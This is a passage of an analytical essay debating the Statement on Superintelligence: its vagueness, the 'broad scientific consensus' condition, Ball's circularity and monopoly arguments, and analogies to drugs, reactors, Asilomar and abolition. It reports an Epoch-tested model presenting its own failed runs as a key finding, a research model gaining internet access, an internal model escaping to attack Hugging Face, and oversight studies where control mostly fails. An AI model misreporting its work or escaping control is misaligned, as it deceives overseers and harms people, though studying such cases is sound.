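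Ball thought entrenched interests would make the problem worse. AI threatens many established businesses and professions by being useful, and they would use a licensing body as a "cudgel" against it. He said this had happened in medicine. Regulators designed the FDA's trials assuming that a disease is much the same in everyone who has it. Researchers now think that cancers differ from patient to patient and need personalised treatments, which are hard to test in large trials, but the organisations that run the trials have an interest in keeping them. When Tegmark asked whether he would close the FDA, Ball said that it needed profound reform and that drugs still needed testing.

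Ball was arguing about costs, and he accepted part of the opposing case. He agreed that lawsuits cannot deal with the worst disasters, because if someone used a model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the claims would bankrupt OpenAI and leave the victims mostly uncompensated. For biological weapons, he preferred rules at physical choke points, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, to rules on the model.

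How serious a drawback is acceptable depends on the size of the danger. Ball put the probability of catastrophe at 0.01%, while Tegmark put it at over 90% if there is no regulation. (Labenz reports that Ball later said he had made up his number on the spot, since he considers the concept unserious.) Taken literally, Ball's number implies 800,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. But Tegmark believes that self-driving cars could soon save more than a million lives a year. On Ball's number, a regulator that removed the entire risk but delayed those cars by a year would therefore do more harm than good, while on Tegmark's the delay would hardly matter. This makes scope creep close to a decisive objection for someone who shares Ball's estimate, but a minor nuisance for someone who shares Tegmark's.

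### Tegmark's second reply: vague on purpose

Later in the debate, Tegmark came back to the wording. Many people had asked him why FLI had not made the Statement concrete enough to become law. He said the vagueness was deliberate, "not a bug, but a feature".

Tegmark compared the Statement to the demand for laws against child pornography. Before those laws existed, someone could have objected that the demand was too vague because it did not say whether childhood ends at 16 or 18, or what counts as pornography. Broad agreement that there should be some kind of ban created the political will, and experts then settled the details. Tegmark hoped the Statement would build political will in the same way, by showing people how many others oppose an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. Skilled drafters, among whom he included Ball, could then write the law.

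The comparison correctly describes the order in which many laws come about. It would be unreasonable to demand a finished statute from every petition, and an unclear boundary does not show that the cases well inside it are unclear. Labenz defends his signature in much this way. He says nobody yet knows enough about superintelligence to write perfect policy language, but he is glad to have helped make it common knowledge that many well-informed people think the race is a bad idea.

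The two cases differ in other ways. Legislators who drafted child-protection laws could check their wording against existing material, but no superintelligence exists to check a definition against. A child-protection law can also set the age at 18 instead of 16 without prohibiting anything society wants to keep, whereas a law on superintelligence that sets its threshold slightly too low may prohibit the most useful machine anyone has built. Ball made this point with his GPT-7 example.

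Drafting can also break up the coalition that formed around the vague version. Supporters of a child-protection law would mostly have accepted either age limit. Signatories who want a permanent ban, an FDA for AI, or no new agency at all would be harder to satisfy with one bill. Ball said he would not have had the same "visceral negative reaction" to a statement that called for investigation, or for guarantees that laboratories could back with tests. Asking for that might have gained FLI a little support from people like him, but it would surely have lost some from people who wanted a prohibition.

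Tegmark's two replies are also in tension. If the law is easy to write and needs no definition of superintelligence, FLI could have asked for it directly, in fewer words than the Statement uses: companies should have to satisfy independent experts that a powerful AI system is controllable before they release it. The defence of vagueness works better if the law is hard to draft and people have to agree on the aim first. Ball's objections suggest that it is hard to draft, so this defence is the stronger reply, but it supports the Statement as a way of building support and not as the outline of a law.

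### GPT-7 and the systems of late 2026

Ball expected GPT-7 by roughly 2030. A year after the debate, AI systems already matched part of the description.

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported in early December that AIs, or humans with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months, and called frontier systems "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

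That is not yet "all the outstanding problems". OpenAI released hundreds of results at once in October, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that its model had produced 372 of them from about 4,000 open problems. About 63% of the 372 were full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. But later in the debate Ball described GPT-7 again, this time as a system that solves many problems that had defeated people, in some cases for centuries. A system that helps to prove a 167-year-old conjecture roughly fits that second description.

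The evidence on the other abilities is more mixed. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and humans supervised the work, so the humans Tegmark refers to were still in the loop. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in physics, which is impressive but far short of a century of science in a decade. None of these results tests whether a model is a better lawyer than anyone alive.

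The systems look least like GPT-7 in ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and marks the work as it would an employee's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none of six models met the standard on any task. In the previous round, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) described in October in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the leading models satisfied 65% of the marking criteria, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. One model ran an experiment with such a tight limit on output that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch's result slightly understates the models' ability, because Epoch had removed a basic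 chart-making task after a model learned to do it acceptably most of the time.

A system can therefore be superhuman in mathematics and still do work that a small research group would not accept. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Ethan Mollick's term for this, "jagged AGI". This unevenness makes the choice of definition matter much more than it did in 2025.

| Reading of the prohibition | What it would forbid in December 2026 |
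|---|---|
| Context paragraph: significantly better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No released system |
| Press release: better than all humans at most cognitive tasks | Probably none, unless the list of tasks leans heavily towards mathematics and programming |
| Better than all humans in one important field | The systems that solve open mathematical problems, and much older specialised tools |
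| Mowshowitz's test: a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence | Possibly some training runs and automated research programmes, but not ordinary use of current models |
| Tegmark's outcomes-based law | Release of any powerful system whose maker could not satisfy the regulator |

Epoch's finding settles the first row. Epoch's standard is the work of a competent employee, and a model that falls short of it on every task does not outperform all humans on essentially all tasks. The strict definition would have allowed the whole wave of mathematical results, which is good evidence against Ball's fear that a ban must also block things people want.

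The single-field reading shows that the fear also had some basis. A legislator who heard in October 2026 that a machine had solved hundreds of open problems might easily have called it superintelligent and drafted a law on that basis. That law would also forbid AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Tegmark praised AlphaFold in the debate as "absolutely superhuman" and wants to keep it.

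OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2, still below the model number at which Ball expected politicians to stop. Under Mowshowitz's test, a regulator would look less at the mathematics than at the 26% of its AI research that Anthropic gives to its own model. The regulator would then have to judge whether doing this, with people checking, has a substantial chance of producing a superintelligence.

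## "Broad scientific consensus": whether safety can be shown in advance

If a regulator stopped a training run under the Statement, the company could not restart it with evidence about that run alone. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", where "it" refers to the development of superintelligence in general. Unless a government lifted the prohibition only for selected companies, the consensus would have to cover even the least careful company.

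Suppose five companies are ready to start building superintelligence on the day the prohibition ends. Scientists give four of them a 99% chance each of doing it safely, but give the fifth, which is behind its rivals and short of money, only 80%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five do it safely is about 77%. A careful scientist could not agree that development "will be" safe, even though nobody in this example doubts the methods.

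AI researchers have no special expertise in company conduct. They can judge whether a technique for controlling a system works, but people who study firms and governments are better placed to say whether a company will skip it under pressure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, drafted a treaty to put a prohibition like the Statement's into practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* deals with the two problems separately. Its possible conditions for ending the prohibition include an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work. They also include a globally monitored development project "that proceeds with due caution", so the scientists would not have to vouch for every company.

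Paraphrases often replace the Statement's "broad scientific consensus" with proof. The Future of Life Institute's own poll summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), does this. It presents the same 64% result first as support for waiting until superhuman AI is "proven safe and controllable" and later until there is "scientific agreement". Ball objected to the words "until proven safe", which are not in the Statement. Proof is usually a stricter standard than consensus. For example, scientists broadly agree that commercial flying is safe, though nobody has proved that the next flight will land safely.

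Even in its exact wording, the first condition leaves at least four things open:

- Which scientists count. Tegmark wants experts with no money at stake to judge safety, but this would exclude the company researchers who know the strongest models best.
- What share of them must agree. "Broad" could mean two-thirds or 97%.
- How much risk is compatible with "safely". Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but do not give a figure they would accept.
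- Who announces that the consensus exists. When FLI's pollsters asked who should determine the path of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a very close second.

A drafter who specified what share of scientists must agree would also have to specify how much risk is acceptable. Suppose 900 of 1,000 scientists put the chance of extinction at 1%, and the other 100 put it at 50%. Nine in ten agree that the risk is small, but the average estimate is 5.9%.

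### Ball's circularity objection

Ball thought that a prohibition would make the condition impossible to meet. In October 2025, by Marketing AI Institute's account, he mainly asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. A month later, in the debate with Tegmark, he took a more moderate position, saying in The Cognitive Revolution's transcript that researchers have to "build at least big parts of it" and study it in a constrained setting. Scientists will not agree that superintelligence is safe without that evidence, and the prohibition would bar them from gathering it unless a government exempted an approved group, an outcome Ball also feared.

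The October version of the objection lends support to the signatories' concern. If nobody can learn whether a superintelligence is safe until one exists, the company that builds the first one is experimenting on everybody without knowing the outcome, which is roughly what the signatories object to. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, as Ball does, may be willing to go ahead, but then the argument rests on that estimate and the circularity adds little.

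Ball has also given a reason to doubt that people could tell whether a superintelligence was safe, even after building it and watching it behave well for years. In December 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he did not expect people to solve the alignment problem "per se". He added that if AI was creating a lot of economic value, a world where they had solved it would be "very difficult to disentangle" from one where they had not.

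The constrained setting would also have to hold. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI noticed the failure and had time to respond, which is mildly encouraging, but a developer might not have that time with a superintelligence.

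The moderate version is harder to answer, though researchers can learn something about superintelligence from much weaker systems. In the debate, Tegmark cited a study he did with three MIT graduate students of a plan in which people supervise an AI slightly stronger than themselves, which supervises a stronger one, and so on. He said that control failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), gives more varied results. They rated AI models on the scale used for chess players. When the overseer was 400 points weaker than the system it oversaw, a gap at which the stronger chess player would expect to win about ten games in eleven, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in a debating game but only 9% in a war game. It did worse as the systems grew stronger. Tegmark's 92% failure rate is therefore closer to the paper's worst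 result than to its best.

The paper shows that people can gather evidence without building a superintelligence, but its evidence is that one control method would probably fail. It is harder to use weak models to show that a method would succeed, because a stronger system may find an attack that none of them tried.

thezvi records a reply to Ball from a participant named Simeon, who said that people can prove a technology safe before they build it and that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power. Mowshowitz disagreed about proof. He did not think that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and wanted developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other things, since never building it would also have large costs. This standard fits the word "safely" better than proof does. It also disposes of Ball's complaint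 in the debate that nobody can prove a negative. But Mowshowitz describes the acceptable risk of extinction only as "very low" and "not zero", so scientists would still need a number from somebody.

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Simeon's claim depends on what people build and test before they get permission. The debate supplied three cases.

Before the FDA approves a drug, the company tests the finished compound on animals, then on a few dozen volunteers, and eventually on hundreds or thousands of patients. Tegmark similarly said the makers of thalidomide should have tried it on "a small number of mothers" and seen what happened to their babies. This comparison favours Ball, since the most important evidence comes from the finished product. But a harmful drug injures the people who take it, so a small trial limits the harm. Tegmark fears a superintelligence that takes control, and a trial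 of that system with a hundred users could go as badly as a full release.

Ball argued, using aircraft as an example, that regulators approve positive facts about parts and procedures. But manufacturers also build the whole aircraft, and test pilots fly it before it carries passengers. Checking parts is useful because engineers know how the failure of one part affects the others. Nobody has an equivalent parts list for a large neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that an automated process sets during training. Scher and colleagues write that no one can say with any certainty why an AI made a particular choice.

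Aviation standards also came out of decades of accidents. Ball thinks it is usual and healthy for standards to develop gradually from experience, after people have used a technology and courts have dealt with the harm. He warned that regulators who write standards first tend to make them unrealistic. Tegmark agreed that learning from mistakes had worked for fire and cars, but said that nobody would want to regulate hydrogen bombs this way and that superintelligence was even more dangerous.

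The reactor limit is the strongest example for Simeon because it applies before construction. Tegmark's figure for meltdowns is a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guideline, not a law. To estimate the risk, engineers list the chains of failures that could damage the core and combine the probabilities of each step. Those probabilities come largely from how pumps and valves have performed in operating plants. The commission published the first full calculation of this kind in 1975, when dozens of American power reactors were already running.

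The first reactor is a closer parallel to the first superintelligence. Before Enrico Fermi's team started a self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, they built a series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain one. They measured how neutrons multiplied in each and calculated how large a pile would have to be to sustain a reaction. They had built big parts of the reactor, as Ball says researchers must, but at a size they knew to be harmless.

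AI developers cannot calculate a safe size in this way. Scher and colleagues want legal limits on the computing power used in training. They concede that nobody knows what scale would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they set the limits low.

Simeon seems to be right about the next model of a familiar technology, but not about the first of a new kind, so his reply does not fully answer Ball's moderate objection. The obvious remedy is to let researchers work on systems well below the threshold, which Mowshowitz's reading of the Statement permits. But Ball said in October that he did not understand how existing research could proceed in practice, and the thirty-word Statement contains no assurance that it could.

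### "Never" instead of "until"

In the same comment, Ball accepted a comparison between the Statement and the campaign to abolish slavery. His concern was the condition, and he said he would have "remained silent" if the Statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever".

This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement. He had imagined that the drafters added the condition as a compromise to make the text more appealing to people like Ball, but wrote, "I guess they were wrong."

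Ball's preference for a "never" statement makes some sense, because "never" is a moral position that people can hold without designing an institution. Waiting until scientists agree implies tests, people to run them, and permission for somebody to build the system being tested, and Ball objected to those arrangements. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball was wrong about his own preference and would have objected to a "never" statement too, in different words. This seems likely, since Ball expected any ban to cover GPT-7, and under a permanent ban that restriction would never end.

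The concession did appeal to some other people. In the comments on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, one person who distrusted the demand for public buy-in wrote that they would happily sign a statement containing only the scientific condition. Another commenter argued that people who never want superintelligence and people who want it only once it is safe would recommend the same actions for now. The two groups would disagree about what to do if safety research succeeded. Tegmark wrote in the post that it "remains controversial" whether any superintelligence could meet agreed safety standards. If none could, both groups would keep recommending the same actions.

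A ban with no stated exit would not necessarily be permanent either. *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track*, a LessWrong post co-written by Ishual, defends a separate statement supporting a ban without specifying how it would end. Ishual and the co-author argue that every ban can end by default if scientists and the public come to favour lifting it and somebody makes the case successfully. They concede that a ban can outlast the consensus, citing nuclear power and the FDA. On this view, the Statement's two conditions mostly describe how a ban would end anyway, and add a commitment not to end it sooner.

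By July 2026 Kokotajlo was supporting a different kind of limit. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), he and five co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Their plan would slow research, force AI laboratories to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. A fixed date removes the need to decide which scientists must agree. But because the date does not depend on progress in safety, the delay could end with the safety problem unsolved.

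### Measuring agreement among scientists

Researchers can quantify a scientific consensus, as they have done in climate science. For *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), John Cook and colleagues collected the abstracts of 11,944 papers published between 1991 and 2011, and volunteers rated whether each one endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming. About two-thirds took no position, and 97.1% of the rest endorsed it. Cook's team also asked authors to rate their own papers and got almost the same result.

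This method would be difficult to apply to superintelligence. Cook's 97% excludes abstracts that took no position, and only 33% of all the abstracts endorsed the view. Excluding them is reasonable when most authors take a settled point for granted, but silence about the safety of superintelligence would be harder to interpret. The climate papers also concerned the cause of warming that scientists had already measured. Cook did not ask whether governments would handle that warming well, which would be closer to asking whether superintelligence "will be done safely".

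*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late-2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Scher and colleagues cite one of its results, that 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. With other wordings of the question, the share was as high as 51%. Yet about 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, so researchers can be optimistic about AI and still think it quite dangerous.

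Scher and colleagues cite the 38% in support of a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI is a significant threat. By the climate standard, 38% is far from a broad consensus. They could reply that even a 5% chance of extinction is significant, and that many more researchers would put the risk at least that high. But then whether there is a broad consensus depends heavily on the level of risk, which the Statement does not specify.

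Whether a consensus exists also depends on which experts are asked. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. A panel of safety specialists and a panel of AI researchers at large might therefore disagree about the same system, and both could claim to be the relevant scientists.

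No existing body has the job of declaring a consensus. The closest is probably the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts prepare with the backing of over 30 countries. Its second edition, published in February 2026, described wide disagreement among experts about whether people will lose control of AI, which some consider implausible and others likely. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, also signed the Statement. AI companies might therefore doubt him if he said there was still no consensus, but his fellow signatories would have good reason to believe him if he said there was one.

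There is little doubt that the first condition is unmet now. The Statement puts the burden on people who want to build, so disagreement alone keeps the prohibition in place. Opinion may have shifted a long way in the three years since Grace's survey, but governments would need to know exactly what "broad" means only if the shift were very large, such as a fall from 38% to 5%.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

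In 2026 OpenAI accepted a smaller version of the same burden of proof. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September during its pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that it can yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings "emergent complexity". By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

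A safety case is a much narrower test than the Statement's because it covers one company's system and the company can judge it without wider consensus. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, insiders make that judgment. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of ability during development, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risks even before considering release, but "sufficiently" is as open to argument as the Statement's "safely".

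Working in stages weakens Ball's circularity objection. If a developer has to justify each further step of training with evidence from earlier steps, nobody has to choose between proving everything in advance and finding out at the end. But this works only if danger shows up in one stage before it becomes unmanageable in the next. The emergent complexity that worries OpenAI is a reason to doubt that danger will always show up in time.

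OpenAI has full access to its own models and strong commercial reasons to show that they are safe, but it does not expect to match the rigour of an aircraft maker soon, even for systems well short of superintelligence. The first condition would require outside scientists with less access to be confident about a far more capable system, and about everyone who might build one.

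## "Prohibition": the October 2025 dispute over what the statement would require

The signatories disagreed on whether they had called for a ban. In the launch press release, Stuart Russell described the Statement as a request for adequate safety measures on a technology that its developers think might well cause human extinction, and denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense". Yet Hardin quotes Tegmark as saying in the same release that "experts want to ban it".

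Tegmark later suggested in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* how both could be right. He wrote that people can view the FDA's rules as "a strict ban" on releasing medicines that have not passed clinical trials and independent review. A company with an untested drug faces a ban, but once it has good trial results, the same rule is only a safety requirement that it has met.

However, Russell's description leaves out the second condition. Even if a company satisfied every scientist, the prohibition would stay in place while the public still objected, and no safety measure could end it. "Ban" is therefore the more accurate word for what he signed.

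Other signatories softened the prohibition to a pause. Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, by a couple who had held off on earlier "pause AI" appeals, describes the Statement as calling for "a pause on the development of superintelligence".

Mowshowitz's "proximate cause" test was the narrowest reading of the prohibition, and he also set an easier condition for lifting it. He wrote on thezvi that a developer should not go ahead until it makes "a strong case" that doing so is wise, or at least not insane. This is a lower bar than broad scientific consensus, because one developer could make a strong case while most scientists remained unconvinced.

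Sriram Krishnan gave the statement its broadest reading, "Stop AI". As Mowshowitz pointed out, Krishnan did not expect even AGI any time soon, so his label makes more sense as a prediction about enforcement. A regulator who could not tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one might stop both, as Barak's complaint about the wording also implies. But Krishnan would have needed to argue for that prediction, and "Stop AI" poorly describes what the signatories asked for. A little later, in *AI 140*, Mowshowitz gave him some credit for asking some of the right questions.

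### Ball's monopoly argument

Dean Ball posted his criticism on X on the day of the launch. Paul Roetzer, who runs a marketing and AI business, read most of it aloud a few days later on a SmarterX podcast. Ball called such statements "counterproductive and silly", arguing that they feel nice to sign but nobody can turn them into policy. He then supposed that everyone had agreed on a definition of superintelligence, and tried to work out what a law based on the Statement would lead to.

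| Step in Ball's argument | How he supports it |
|---|---|
| A law forbids superintelligence until someone proves it safe | He stipulates this |
| Nobody can prove it safe without building it | He argues by comparison with a plane, which people have to fly to show that it is flightworthy |
| The law must therefore allow a "sanctioned venue and institution" where people experiment with superintelligence | He infers this from the previous step |
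| All the governments with prohibitions would fund the institution, and the drafters would want every country to join, including US adversaries | He assumes this |
| If the institution succeeded, those governments would have sole control of the technology | He assumes this |
| Governments already have armies, police and a monopoly on legitimate violence, so this is the "worst possible way to build superintelligence" | He argues that it is dangerous, but does not compare it with other ways |

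Ball's argument does not establish that the institution would exist. The Statement contains no exemption for governments, so an official laboratory that built a superintelligence would breach the prohibition. Ball assumes that somebody has to work towards lifting the prohibition, but the words "not lifted before" do not require that. If scientists cannot reach a consensus without building a superintelligence, the prohibition continues, and there is no institution for governments to control. Ball later said that a permanent ban would have bothered him less.

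But many signatories would accept the missing premise. Ball's question is fair to ask of anyone who hopes, as Yoshua Bengio does, that scientists can make superintelligence safe, because they have to say who will do the research in the meantime.

His answer, a consortium of governments, does not follow from his own example. Boeing builds and flies its own prototypes under an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration, and the government never owns the plane. Tegmark's pre-approval regime would work in much the same way. In the debate Shapira hosted, he told Ball that companies would compete to meet the standard and that whoever met it first would get "the big bucks".

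A superintelligence might be different from a prototype plane, which gives Boeing no power over anyone else. If a government believed that a working superintelligence would be a decisive weapon, it would probably not leave one with a private company. The history of nuclear energy gives Ball some support. In 1946 Congress put American fissile material under government ownership. That year the United States also proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic activities and reserved research on atomic explosives for itself. This authority would have been quite close to the body Ball describes, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and it was never created.

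Ball also told Tegmark that he doubted governments would cooperate enough to make a ban work. If he is right, they are also unlikely to form a global cartel. He can consistently say that a ban would be bad whether it failed or succeeded, but his doubts about cooperation give him less reason to fear the cartel.

The weakest part of the argument is the word "worst", which requires a comparison. Private companies could also use superintelligence to dominate other people. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ball worries about dangerous "power imbalances" if AI companies reach market values of $50 trillion, well above the annual output of the American economy. In the post, however, he discussed only what governments would do with such power. By the debate he had softened the claim to say that a monopoly "could be dangerous".

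Roetzer said he disagreed with nothing in Ball's post. He also said that AI "absolutely" needs regulation and that the current race did not feel like the safest way to proceed. So someone can accept Ball's whole argument against a global monopoly and still want the race to slow down. Roetzer mainly doubted whether the superpowers, already struggling to settle other disputes, could negotiate about this one.

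### Alexander's reply and the abolition of slavery

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Ball on X. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* summarises his reply as a defence of statements of consensus, which can motivate people to work out a detailed policy. By Mowshowitz's fuller account, Alexander made three points:

- People can declare an aim before they know how to achieve it. Once they can see that many others share the aim, they can come up with specific plans.
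- A prohibition need not take the form Ball assumed.
- Even if it did, Ball had not explained why his scenario would be worse than doing nothing.

The exchange turned to the abolition of slavery, and Ball accepted that the comparison made sense. It supports the signatories more than he seems to have noticed. Abolition in practice, like the operational version of the Statement that Ball imagined, included terms that were hard to endorse. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament paid £20 million in compensation, all of it to the slaveholders, and made most of the freed people work for their former owners for several more years as "apprentices". Many abolitionists hated these terms, but few people would now say that they should have kept quiet about slavery until the terms of compensation had been drafted.

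The history also partly supports Ball. The London committee that started the British campaign in 1787 decided to attack the slave trade before slavery itself. Officials could inspect ships and ports, and Parliament was more likely to vote against a trade than against property in the colonies. Even with a goal that a law could enforce, the campaigners took 20 years to succeed.

Ball objected to the Statement's condition, which has no equivalent in the demand for abolition. He added that what Alexander described sounded like "an entirely different policy outcome" from the one he thought the Statement suggested.

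This remark is good evidence for Ball's first complaint, that the Statement is hard to turn into a specific policy, because two well-informed people read the same thirty words and imagined different policies. But it weakens his second complaint, because if Alexander's policy is also a possible reading, the Statement does not commit anyone to a global monopoly. Ball can criticise the signatories for leaving the choice open or for choosing a government cartel, but not for both.

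Tegmark also used child labour as an example, to make the same point he later made about child pornography. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence. Mowshowitz agreed that such restrictions are easier to implement but doubted that this mattered.

It matters somewhat less than Ball suggests, because early child labour laws were also hard to apply. When Parliament barred children under nine from most textile mills in 1833, England had no civil register of births, so surgeons certified children's ages by looking at them, and many employers cheated. Still, a surgeon who mistook an eight-year-old for a nine-year-old could correct the error at the next inspection, while a regulator who wrongly cleared a superintelligence might not be able to correct the mistake.

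In the replies that Mowshowitz reprinted, Ball did not answer Alexander's question about doing nothing, which here means letting companies build superintelligence as soon as they can. Anyone who prefers that to a consortium of governments must think either that companies are likely to keep control of what they build, or that tyranny by the consortium would be worse than losing control. Ball's low estimate of the risk suggests he thinks the first, so his argument here depends less on the form of the institution than on how dangerous he thinks the technology is.

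He has since given more attention to that danger. By September 2026 Ball was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote a personal essay about "self-sovereign" AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing capacity and operate beyond human control. In October 2025 he had asked who would hold the power if governments built superintelligence, but the essay describes a future in which no government or company holds it.

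### Whether the critics had a third option

Mowshowitz complained that Ball and Krishnan left people with only two choices: either companies build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, or the world sets up an organisation with nearly unchecked power to stop them. He did not believe these were the only choices, and he thought people should be able to say together that they opposed the first without endorsing the second. In *AI 140* he wrote, more sarcastically, that critics were scolding people for opposing superintelligence without a safe plan for stopping it, while proposing to build it without a safe plan for doing so.

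The charge was partly unfair. Ball told Tegmark that he preferred practical, incremental work that improves the odds. That is a third option for the present, and Mowshowitz said he was all for it. Neither man said in the exchange what Ball would want if that work was unfinished when a company became able to build a superintelligence.

Some people who had not signed already held a middle position. Tegmark divided the AI safety community into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who do not want to race. One commenter on his LessWrong post was annoyed that he did not seem to understand a view that fits neither group. The commenter wanted a serious attempt at global coordination and investment in safety in case that failed, and thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone in the meantime.

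Simeon argued that other arrangements would be as safe as Ball's consortium while concentrating power much less. Human reproductive cloning illustrates his point that governments can ban a technology without centralising power. Britain outlawed it in 2001, as many other countries have done, and none of them set up an official institute to study how to do it safely. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to maintain because superintelligence, unlike human cloning, could offer a great commercial or military advantage.

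In July 2026 Ball himself supported a third option. He was one of 1,224 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes him as saying that he did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but failing to plan for one "would be negligent". He no longer assumed that every country had to take part from the start, and wrote that the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with".

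The letter does not call for a prohibition, or even for a slowdown now, so Ball did not reverse his position by signing it. Like the Statement, though, it is vague. As Mowshowitz notes, it does not specify the interventions. Ball's willingness to sign an open-ended request to prepare suggests that he objected to more than the vagueness of the Statement's call for a prohibition.

### Restraint without a law

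The commenter who told Barak that the Statement need not lead to laws gave the 1975 Asilomar moratorium on recombinant DNA as an example. That case included both a voluntary prohibition and the sort of official laboratory that worried Ball.

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria. No law required anyone to comply, but as far as anyone knows, everybody did. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could restart under safety precautions that depended on the risk. This ended what is popularly called the Asilomar moratorium, after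 about seven months.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the precautions into formal guidelines in 1976. Researchers then tested one of the original fears in a maximum-containment government laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and checked whether the bacteria infected mice. The results were reassuring, and the NIH relaxed its rules. The laboratory was a sanctioned venue where people experimented with a suspect technology until they had evidence that it was safe, much as Ball had imagined. It did not lead to a government monopoly. By then Genentech, a private company founded to exploit recombinant DNA, was already using bacteria to make human insulin.

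Asilomar therefore shows that an official test site does not have to become the owner of the technology. It is weaker evidence that AI companies would hold back voluntarily. In 1974 the researchers were mostly academics who depended on public grants, and they had no products to protect, so they lost little by postponing the experiments. AI companies have investors, customers and rivals. Tegmark says he personally invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the Statement, and he says none did.

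### Secrecy

Barak's prediction that a prohibition would drive AI development into secrecy has a precedent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes where tens of thousands of people worked on banned weapons. The convention did not provide for routine inspections, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

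Biopreparat shows that a state can hide a huge programme when a treaty has no inspectors. Barak's objection depends on the stronger claim that a prohibition would hide work that would otherwise have been open. Biopreparat does not show that the treaty had this effect, since the Soviet Union had developed biological weapons before 1972 and would very probably not have published its results without a convention.

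It is also doubtful how open AI development would be without a prohibition. Companies test their strongest models internally before release, and outsiders often know little about them. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared about a week after news that an internal OpenAI model had escaped and attacked another company, the AI platform Hugging Face. Jason Wolfe, a colleague of Barak's at OpenAI who signed that letter, wanted stronger rules on transparency about training and internal use as a first step, followed by the capacity for international agreements that countries can verify. He sees transparency and restraint as supporting each other. Barak is probably right about a prohibition that only threatens punishment, but his case is much less clear if the prohibition also requires disclosure.

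### Futility

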